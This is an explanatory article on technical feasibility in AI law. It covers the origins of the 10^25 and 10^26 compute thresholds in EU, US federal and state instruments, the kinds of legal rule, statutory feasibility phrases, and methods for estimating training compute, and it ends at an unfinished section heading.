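# Technical feasibility in AI regulation: compute thresholds, capability limits and engineering constraints

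## What does technical feasibility mean in a law on AI?

A legal requirement on AI is technically feasible if developers can meet it, and regulators can measure and check it, with methods that exist or will exist by the deadline. Some laws identify the most powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them, which assumes that this computation can be measured. Others require safeguards that developers must be able to build, such as a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) does both, and it repeatedly uses phrases such as "as far as this is technically feasible" to allow for requirements that may prove impossible to meet in full.

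### Training, inference and the FLOP

An AI model of the kind these laws target is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training is the process of running data through the model and adjusting the parameters until the outputs improve. Inference is what happens afterwards: someone types a question, a computer applies the finished parameters to it, and an answer comes out. Roughly speaking, a developer pays for training once, at great expense, and for inference every time anyone uses the model. (The AI Act also uses "infer" more loosely, when it defines an AI system as one that works out from its input how to generate outputs. That usage has nothing to do with counting computation.)

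Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, and inference compute is the number used each time the model is run afterward. Both are counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The similar-looking FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second.

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which defends the use of compute counts in law, shows how to convert processor time into a count of operations (FLOP). An Nvidia A100, a common AI processor, is rated at 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP over a week. To reach 10^25 FLOP, a developer would need around 53,000 processor-weeks, or about a thousand A100s running for a year. In practice it would need rather more, because real training runs fall short of the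 rated speed.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10^25 operations, while President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which a later order revoked in January 2025, set one at 10^26, ten times as large. By Heim and Koessler's rough estimate, the computing for a final training run costs $7 million at the lower threshold and $70 million at the higher one. They also report that the compute used in large training runs grew about fourfold a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes only about twenty months.

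According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), that executive order also set a speed threshold, which covered cloud companies hosting computer clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second if the network linking the machines was fast enough too. A cluster running at that speed would take a million seconds, or just under twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and reports that all of them attach their duties to training compute and none to inference.

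### Three questions in one word

Someone who calls a rule infeasible may mean that developers cannot do what it requires, that regulators cannot measure compliance, or that nobody can comply by the deadline at a bearable cost. A hypothetical rule helps to distinguish these meanings: no developer may release a model above X unless Y.

Suppose a law requires a mark in every sentence a model writes, one that survives any amount of rewording. The rule fails if no engineer knows how to build the mark, even if a regulator could test for it in an afternoon and the deadline is generous. Article 50(2) of the AI Act makes a milder demand, requiring providers to mark synthetic output so that machines can detect it. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) examined pairing a watermark, a pattern hidden in the text itself, with signed credentials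 attached to the content. The pairing is fairly robust, but an attacker can remove the credentials and edit the text so that words the model never wrote appear to carry its mark. Schmitt, Sahitaj and colleagues (2026) argue that in automated fact-checking, tracking where each part of a text came from is not feasible when editors and a model revise it repeatedly.

Suppose instead that Y is easy and X is a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The developer knows how many chips it ran and for how long, so it can stay below the threshold if it wants to, but the regulator has to rely on what the developer reports. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no existing regime has an independent technical way to confirm that a reported figure is accurate, or that a developer has disclosed all the training runs it should have. Heim and Koessler list external verifiability among the advantages of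 training compute, because a cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model. Both can be right, because Heim and Koessler describe a check that someone could set up, and as of April 2026 no regime had done so. Until one does, the rule binds developers who report honestly and does little about those who don't. Even honest developers may count compute differently, since in 2024 Heim and Koessler found no standard method.

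Suppose a law gives developers twelve months to get a certificate from an approved laboratory that their model meets a published technical standard. Developers can build to a standard and regulators can check a certificate, but the rule fails on the day it takes effect if the committee needs three years to write the standard, or if there are only two laboratories for forty developers. Something similar happened to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. In the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act, legislators acknowledged that the standards and the national arrangements for supervision and testing were late, and that compliance had become a heavier burden than they expected. Cost should be considered along with time because money can often make up for a short deadline. For example, a company with a large legal department can work around a missing standard,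 which a firm of ten people usually cannot do.

Separating these questions is useful in practice because the problems have different remedies. Extending a deadline does not help a regulator that has no tool for measuring compliance. The regulator needs more funding, or the law needs a different requirement. A company that says "not feasible" when it means "expensive this year" has a case for more time, but a much weaker case for an exemption.

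### Four kinds of rule

A mistaken engineering assumption does more harm in some kinds of rule than in others. Legislators can choose from four main kinds, and the European Union's AI Act contains all of them.

A trigger attaches further duties to a measurable fact, so engineers only have to measure that fact to determine whether the duties apply. When a general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute, the AI Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and the duties that follow include evaluating the model, testing it adversarially, reporting serious incidents and protecting it against theft and attack. Heim and Koessler point to a similar trigger in the EU's Digital Services Act, under which an online platform must assess its systemic risks once it has 45 million monthly users in the Union.

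A performance requirement specifies a result and lets engineers choose the method, but someone has to be able to tell whether they have achieved the result. Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The same article directs the Commission to encourage new benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that legislators did not think the existing ones were good enough.

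A law prescribes a technique when it names the method to be used. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the log must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. Engineers can tell immediately whether they can build such a log, and an inspector can check whether they did. However, the law still requires the method after engineers have found a better one.

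Developers can usually comply with a prohibition without inventing anything. Article 5 bans AI systems that infer the emotions of employees or students, except for medical or safety reasons, and a company can comply by not selling one. The regulator has the harder task of finding violators. A ban that the European Union added in 2026 is more complicated. It covers systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, including systems built for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable, reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The ban therefore includes a performance requirement, which brings the usual measurement problems.

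A legal duty to achieve a result can also become a duty to use specific techniques when it is put into practice. Article 50(2) requires that machines be able to detect output as artificial. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the documents that put the article into practice, shows that the official guidelines treat watermarks as one technique among several. But the code of practice makes both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark mandatory for providers who adhere to it.

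### Triggers and caps

Most of today's compute thresholds trigger obligations rather than cap the size of a model, though some proposals would set caps. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews eight proposals on international AI agreements and how to verify them. It separates "strict" thresholds, above which training is prohibited, from "regulated" ones, above which it requires a licence or monitoring. Four of the eight proposals give numbers, and their strict limits on training compute range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. One would ban training above 10^25 FLOP, the same threshold at which a developer in Europe must submit a notification.

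Any such threshold will misclassify some models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that most risks vary continuously while a threshold makes a sharp cut, so useful thresholds are compromises between what policymakers care about and what they can measure. But the consequences of misclassification are very different for a trigger and a cap.

If a harmless model is just above 10^25, its provider can argue under Article 52 of the European Union's act that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider can still release the model, with more testing and paperwork than it needed. Under a cap, nobody would train the model or find out that it was harmless. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model just below the line as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's scientific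 panel. A simple cap has no way to correct either kind of error. Legislators could write exceptions into a cap, but each one would make it more like a trigger.

A trigger that catches a harmless model still wastes money on evaluations, and one that misses a dangerous model leaves it unexamined until someone notices it. Heim and Koessler conclude, it seems rightly, that the cruder a measure is, the lighter and less final the duties attached to it should be. In their scheme, training compute is used to select models for closer examination, and the results determine which safeguards those models need.

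### How statutes word it

Legislators tend to allow for feasibility by including a stock phrase in the duty, and each phrase requires a different test. The AI Act has several. An older phrase, "reasonably practicable", comes from British workplace law. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide that the Health and Safety Executive wrote for its own staff, explains how inspectors apply it.

| Phrase | Where it appears | What the court or regulator must decide |
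|---|---|---|
| "generally acknowledged state of the art" | European Union AI Act, Articles 8(1) and 50(2) | What the field as a whole accepts as current practice, which may be less than one leading laboratory can do |
| "as far as this is technically feasible" | Article 50(2), with similar words in Article 9(5) | How far existing techniques could have gone, and whether the provider went that far |
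| "when technically feasible" | Article 14(3), on human oversight | Whether the provider could have built the oversight measure into the system, yes or no |
| "as resilient as possible" | Article 15(4), on errors and faults | Whether the provider left any further protection unused |
| "reasonable and adequate" safeguards | The 2026 ban on intimate images | Whether the safeguards match the state of the art and also demonstrably work |
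| "reasonably practicable" | Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 | Whether the money, time and trouble would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk |

The British phrase, "reasonably practicable", has the most developed case law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that it is narrower than "physically possible". The owner of a workplace must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, and escapes the duty only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. According to HSE, spending £1 million to spare five people bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. Between these extremes, a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefits are worth.

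Taken literally, "technically feasible" ignores cost, so a measure can be technically feasible and still ruinously expensive. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act addresses this by listing the costs of implementation alongside feasibility. Article 9(5) has no such list, although Article 9 as a whole covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or by providing information. The recital behind Article 50(2) also ties feasibility to "available techniques", so the duty changes as the technology does. A technology-forcing rule, by contrast, deliberately demands more than current technology delivers.

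An advantage of "state of the art" is that its meaning can change without an amendment, but somebody still has to decide when it has changed. HSE tells its inspectors that a high standard does not become the legal minimum just because a few employers have adopted it; HSE must first evaluate it and recognise it as good practice. Where a technology is too new for any recognised good practice, inspectors directly compare the risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it. Much of AI is in that position, and a regulator will have little evidence for deciding whether a technique is "generally acknowledged" if only three companies use it and none has published it.

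### How engineers' knowledge reaches a rule

Lawyers need engineers' help to answer these questions. The most open way for engineers to contribute is through public consultations, which anyone may answer; the European Union cites such consultations among its reasons for the 2026 amendments. Expert panels are less open, and the AI Act's scientific panel can alert the Commission to particular models. Standards bodies probably have more influence than either, at least over detail. A company that follows a European harmonised standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirement, so the engineers on the committee largely decide what counts as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Until the standards for general-purpose models exist, codes of practice serve in their place. Under Article 56, the Commission's AI Office may invite model providers to help draw up these codes, while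 academics, civil society and independent experts "may support the process", so the regulated companies have the most direct role in the drafting.

Regulators can also employ engineers. The 2026 amendments call on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise. Companies also lobby through position papers and meetings with officials. They often know better than anyone what their systems can do, but they would pay for the requirement under discussion, so their claims that something is infeasible are most useful when the regulator has staff who could test them.

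## Where did the compute thresholds in AI law come from?

Nearly all the compute thresholds in AI law come from two numbers that governments chose in late 2023. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October, set its main threshold at 10^26 operations, and the European Union's negotiators agreed on 10^25 in early December. Neither text includes a calculation to support its number. California, New York and Illinois later adopted the American number.

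### The American number

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) set three thresholds, two of which applied to models. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, and the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, was 10^23. Companies developing or planning to develop models above these thresholds had to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected the models from theft, who held the weights (the finished parameters) and how the models had performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour.

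The third threshold applied to computing clusters and was set at a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. Anyone who acquired, built or owned such a cluster had to report its location and total computing power if its machines were in a single data centre and connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

All three numbers were placeholders that applied until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions. The order required the Secretary to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence first, and to keep the conditions updated. Section 4.2 gives no reason for any of the three numbers.

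The closest thing to a reason for 10^26 is one sentence of Senate testimony from 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the executive order. The witness, Jeff Alstott, had earlier worked on technology policy at the White House and was then at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) suggested that the threshold could be 10^26 operations, which he described as several times larger than any previous AI system, but he didn't claim that models become dangerous at that point.

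*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, lists several other proposals from 2023 that set thresholds at similar levels. In April, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, proposed to another Senate subcommittee that developers report training runs at 10^27 operations. In July, Gillian Hadfield and colleagues proposed a national registry of models, starting slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In September, a report from The Future Society, a think tank, proposed prohibiting development at 10^26. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, so 10^26 was about five times the compute used to train the largest well-known model. It seems to have been a round number meant to capture the next generation of models.

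Alstott wanted heavier duties than the reporting the order required. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to secure them against theft and submit them to independent assessment before, during and after training, and unsafe models might have been held back from release. He had also suggested a lower threshold for hardware, with clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips to be reported. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip that year, can in theory perform about 2,000 trillion low-precision operations per second, so 10,000 of them reach only a fifth of the order's cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second. Whoever set that threshold either wanted to cover fewer clusters than Alstott did or used a different calculation.

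The origin of the biological threshold is harder still to trace, because Alstott's testimony has no compute figure for biological models. Pistillo and colleagues offer a rationale for a separate threshold: specialised models need less compute than general ones, so a general threshold would miss the ones that might help someone design a pathogen. That explains why the number is lower, but not why it is 10^23 rather than 10^22 or 10^24. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that a regulator may struggle to verify how much of a model's training data was biological. The threshold depends on that share, because it covers only models trained "primarily" on biological data.

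Did the White House get the 10^26 threshold from RAND? In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny demanding an account of RAND's role. His letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) cites a Politico report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4. It also cites a RAND spokesperson, who described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.

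Cruz is hostile to the administration, and the same letter accuses it of using AI policy to censor Americans. He also overstates when he writes that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations, since the order contained no independent assessment of the kind Alstott wanted. But even by the spokesperson's account RAND contributed something, Politico pointed to the right section, and the number is the same. The order's 10^26 threshold probably came from RAND, although only the drafts could prove it.

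Commerce proposed permanent reporting rules in September 2024. It had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the placeholders were never replaced.

### The European number

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no compute threshold. Negotiators added one during the final negotiations, and the public record of that change consists mostly of press reports. Pistillo and colleagues cite two articles from Euractiv, a news outlet that covers EU politics. From the first, dated 20 November 2023, they infer that an earlier draft may have set the threshold above 10^26. The second, dated 7 December, gives it as 10^25. If the inference is right, the threshold fell more than tenfold in seventeen days, and nobody has published the reason.

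In recital 111 of the finished act's preamble, legislators justify using compute by describing the amount of training computation as one of the relevant approximations for what a model can do. They do not explain why the presumption of systemic risk should start at 10^25.

According to Pistillo and colleagues, the European threshold of 10^25 covered existing models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, while no known model exceeded the American threshold of 10^26 when they wrote. The two thresholds are the nearest powers of ten below and above the estimate they cite for GPT-4. The tenfold gap therefore looks more like a political disagreement than a scientific one, about whether the rules should apply to models already in use or only to their successors. This is an inference from the numbers, and no negotiator is on record as having reasoned that way.

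Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated in 2024 what a training run at each threshold would cost. His *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* assumes that a developer pays $2 an hour for each H100 chip and gets 40% of its theoretical speed, a good result in practice. Each chip then performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 34.7 million chip-hours and costs $69 million, very close to Heim and Koessler's estimate. Clark added 50% because training runs go wrong, which brought the cost to $104 million for the American threshold and $10.4 million for the European one. With the older A100 chip, at 80 cents an hour and 60% of its theoretical speed, he estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $119 million before any allowance for problems.

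The tenfold difference in price affects how many companies can afford to cross the threshold. Clark argued that very few companies had probably spent $100 million on a single training run, but many had spent more than $10 million, and he guessed that the French company Mistral was one of them. He predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected when it drafted the law.

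That prediction seems right in direction, but we can't score it exactly without knowing how many the negotiators had expected. Computing gets cheaper every year, so smaller and smaller firms can afford the fixed number of operations that cost $10 million to reach in 2024. Others have since advised the Commission to raise the threshold.

### California takes over 10^26

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, three months after Biden's order, and used the same threshold, 10^26 operations, to define the models it covered. Wiener explained the choice publicly, which the order's drafters had not done. That summer, he defended it in a letter to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm campaigning against the bill. He called the threshold a clear way to exclude models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm, according to ABC News' *How do you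 know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* He wrote that the bill would not cover existing public models, which developers had already tested for highly hazardous capabilities.

This is a decent argument for not setting the threshold any lower. It is little evidence of whether models above 10^26 are dangerous, because nobody had one to test. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, told ABC News that the operation count was by general consensus "sort of the best thing we have". Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, had written in July that there was "no clear scientific support" for using it as a proxy for risk. Both statements may well be true.

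Before passing the bill, the legislature added a cost test, so a covered model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further, created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Clark estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would cost $104 million, so the bill's two main tests, one for operations and one for cost, nearly coincided in 2024. Without his allowance for mishaps, the same run costs $69 million, so an efficient developer could have passed 10^26 operations and still escaped the bill. More developers could have done the same as computing prices fell. Over time, an operation threshold covers more companies and a fixed dollar threshold covers fewer, at least for runs of a given size, so a bill that requires both covers only the developers that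 meet the harder test.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected to the basis of the threshold more than to its level. By covering only the largest and most expensive models, he wrote, the bill could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill took no account of where a system was used, for instance in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to the basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules that rested on evidence and could adapt as the technology changed. (The bill also contained a duty to be able to shut a model down, which engineers disputed on other grounds.)

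Meeting Newsom's first two objections would require making SB 1047's scope much wider to cover small dangerous models, but also narrower to exempt large models doing harmless work. A rule based on measured risk could do both, but only if someone is able to measure that risk.

### From the expert report to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom said he would seek advice from outside experts. The resulting working group, led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, published a draft of the California report in March 2025 and the final version in June. The group took no position on any particular bill and did not propose a number to replace 10^26.

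The group preferred compute thresholds to those based on other measures of a developer's investment, but thought that legislators should normally combine compute with something else. It was sceptical of thresholds based on general features of the developer, such as its size. In its comments on the draft, the Institute for Law & AI agreed that compute thresholds, together with other metrics, were preferable to developer-level ones for the time being. It added that any threshold will inevitably become obsolete, and asked the group to put more emphasis on updating thresholds quickly and regularly.

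Wiener had meanwhile introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which he expanded in July 2025, after the final report. Newsom signed it that September. Several of its provisions follow the report closely:

- Large developers must publish the framework they use to manage catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model. The working group had made transparency its central recommendation.
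- Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which corresponds to the group's proposal for reporting adverse events.
- Employees who warn about catastrophic risks get legal protection, as the group had advised.
- The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. The group had asked for a way to update thresholds.

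The law follows the report less closely on third-party evaluation of models. The working group argued for it, but SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators and doesn't require them to hire any.

SB 53 keeps the 10^26-operation threshold for defining a frontier model but drops the $100 million cost test. Its heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The working group had doubted thresholds based on company size, although some scholars favour them. The law uses revenue alongside compute, which is consistent with the advice to combine measures. The statute contains no calculation to support either the 10^26 or the $500 million threshold.

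SB 1047 would have given a start-up with one very expensive model the same duties as Google, but SB 53 gives it lighter duties until its revenue passes a set threshold. The revenue test helps start-ups, but revenue has no obvious connection to what a model can do.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California had enacted SB 53. Its definition of a frontier model was therefore based on the earlier California bill that Newsom had vetoed. The definition covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train.

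The legislature also covered distilled models, which California had not done. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the small model can gain much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. A plain threshold of 10^26 would miss such a model. The text that passed in June 2025 addressed this known weakness of compute thresholds by counting a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself, provided that the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The rule is unusual because it classifies a model by its origin, and to enforce it a regulator would have to know which model was distilled from which.

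Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments, introduced in January 2026, brought it much closer to California's law and replaced the cost-based test for developers with the $500 million revenue test. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which uses the same 10^26 compute threshold and $500 million revenue test.

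This copying helps a company that trains models in several states, because it can count its operations once and know whether it exceeds the threshold in each. But three legislatures using the same number is much weaker evidence for that number than it appears, because they did not arrive at it independently.

### A threshold without a public number

Congress has not put a compute threshold into law. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which contains no compute figure. The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, makes that determination after consulting other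 officials.

On paper, the consequences are light. Developers can volunteer to have a model assessed and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this section to require a licence.

In *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, the blogger thezvi doubts that any major laboratory could really refuse. The post also includes a reaction from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who objected that most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so researchers would not know whether the model they were training was covered. He also guessed that officials were classifying the process to hide that they could not agree on anything better than 10^26 operations. This was a quip, offered without evidence, but no one can refute it while the threshold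 stays secret. The order moves from counting operations to measuring ability, as many critics of compute thresholds had asked, but the secrecy prevents those critics from checking the measurement.

Federal legislation could still affect the state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act. The new version would reportedly override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one.

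| Instrument | Number | What it triggers | Known technical advice | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, general models | 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | Alstott suggested the same figure six weeks earlier | Revoked January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, biological models | 10^23 operations | The same reports | No documented source | Revoked January 2025 |
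| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10^20 operations per second | Reports on location and power | Alstott suggested 10,000 chips, a lower threshold | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Presumption of systemic risk | No documented source; Clark priced it afterwards | In force |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Safety testing and other duties | Wiener's argument that tested models should be exempt | Vetoed September 2024 |
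| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for the heaviest duties | Transparency, incident reports, safety frameworks | Expert report of June 2025, which proposed no number | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Follows California | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue | Safety duties for frontier developers | Follows California | Enacted July 2026 |
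| Executive Order 14409 | None published | Voluntary early access for the government | Classified testing | In effect |

### Advice before and after the number

Alstott's one sentence probably influenced the American threshold more than everything experts wrote about it later. American law had no number in September 2023, so a witness could suggest one without arguing against another. Hooker, Newsom and the California working group later said far more about the weaknesses of compute as a measure. In response, legislators added a cost test, later replaced it with a revenue test, wrote a clause on distillation and ordered an annual review, but they kept the figure of 10^26 through a revocation, a veto and an expert report.

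The European case fits the same pattern, though the evidence is weaker. The threshold may have changed by more than a factor of ten in under three weeks during negotiations. Now that it is law, the Commission needs a delegated act to change it.

Keeping 10^26 may have been reasonable, since the working group offered legislators no alternative and a familiar number is easier to pass than a new one. But both recorded reasons for the number depended on the models that existed at the time. Alstott chose a figure several times larger than the training compute of any existing system, and Wiener wanted to exempt models that developers had already tested. At the fourfold annual growth in training compute that Heim and Koessler reported, a fivefold margin over the largest model lasts about fourteen months. California wrote the number into law two years after Alstott's testimony. If the 2023 order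 had recorded why its drafters chose 10^26, state legislators would at least have had cause to check whether that reasoning still applied.

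## How is training compute counted?

Developers can estimate the compute used in a training run from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Meta published the figures needed for both methods for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024. The first method gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the second about 4.2 × 10^25, both well above the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

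It is often harder to decide which computing counts as training. The European Commission has published guidelines on this. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend somewhat different rules in a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. Heim, of Heim and Koessler, co-wrote the study, which appears in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*.

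### Counting from the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The parameter-based method estimates training compute, C, from the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens processed during training, D:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. The computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to improve the prediction by calculating how much each parameter contributed to the error and how much of the error to pass back to the previous layer. Each calculation takes a multiplication and an addition per parameter, so the backward pass takes four operations. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about two operations per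 parameter per token.

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total. A token counts each time the model trains on it, so a developer that trains on the same data ten times has to multiply D by ten.

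### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the training time and each chip's peak speed, as in Heim and Koessler's A100 example. It then adjusts for utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. Utilisation in language model training is usually between 20% and 60%, according to Erben and colleagues, because chips have to wait for data from memory and for earlier calculations to finish.

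Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a web page that reproduces Meta's documentation, gives 30.84 million hours of H100 time for the 405-billion-parameter model. This figure already combines the number of chips with the time. Nvidia lists the chip's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. At 38% utilisation, the estimate is:

(30.84 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.38 ≈ 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP

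The peak speed has to match the number format used in training. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a developer that trained in 16-bit but used the 8-bit speed would double its estimate. Utilisation is the least certain input. Meta reports 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384, and 38% for a stage of training on very long texts. The calculation above uses 38%. Using 41% would give about 4.5 × 10^25 operations.

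### Why the two figures differ

The hardware-based estimate is about 10% higher than the parameter-based one at 38% utilisation, and about 19% higher at 41%. Part of the gap probably comes from attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in the text. The number of operations this step needs depends on the length of the text, and the 6ND formula leaves them out. Nvidia calculates that training Llama 3.1 405B takes 2.17 × 10^16 operations for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than the formula gives. At that rate, training on all 15.6 trillion tokens would take 4.1 × 10^25 operations.

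The rest is probably time that the chips spent without advancing the model. Meta's paper lists 148 interruptions from faulty processors and 72 from faults in their memory. After a crash, training resumes from the last saved copy, and the chips repeat the work they had done since. The hours may also include fine-tuning after the main run, although Erben and colleagues estimate that one large part of this took only about 1% as much compute as the main run. The two methods would agree exactly if the chips had averaged 34.5% utilisation over all 30.84 million hours, which is plausible for a run with hundreds of interruptions.

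Llama's gap is relatively small. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both figures, which would help a regulator spot mistakes. They also recommend that the regulator use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is about 4.0 × 10^25 for Llama.

### The Commission's guidelines

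The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either method. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

The guidelines date from 18 July 2025. The document and the European Commission's web page for it both carry that date, and Foo (2025) reported the publication for Reuters that day in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*. A note by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) gives the date as 18 July 2026, but this is almost certainly a mistake rather than a sign of a new edition.

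The guidelines explain how to count compute towards the act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and add a much lower threshold of their own. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of the smaller models among its examples were academic or non-profit research projects that did not represent what the act should cover. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 and another 126 possibly above it.

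The criterion is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can be if it is unusually versatile. The Commission chose 10^23 as typical for models with about a billion parameters, the size that a recital of the act associates with generality. But size and compute are only loosely related, as the Commission's examples show. One model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while another with only 600 million is above it because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

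The two thresholds count compute differently. For the 10^23 criterion, a developer counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. The 10^25 threshold uses cumulative compute, which under recital 111 of the act includes compute used for activities meant to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". (Pre-training is the long main training run on a large body of data.) The Commission says it can't list every such activity, so its general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

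Developers may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the estimate they report. They must document their assumptions and give the figure to two significant digits when they notify the Commission. A developer that reports 9.9 × 10^24 could be within the tolerance even if the true figure is nearly 1.3 × 10^25. The average gap that Erben and colleagues found between methods can also exceed the tolerance. If one method gives 1.0 and the other 1.4, and the higher figure is right, the true figure is 40% above the estimate of a developer that reported the lower one.

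### What counts towards the total

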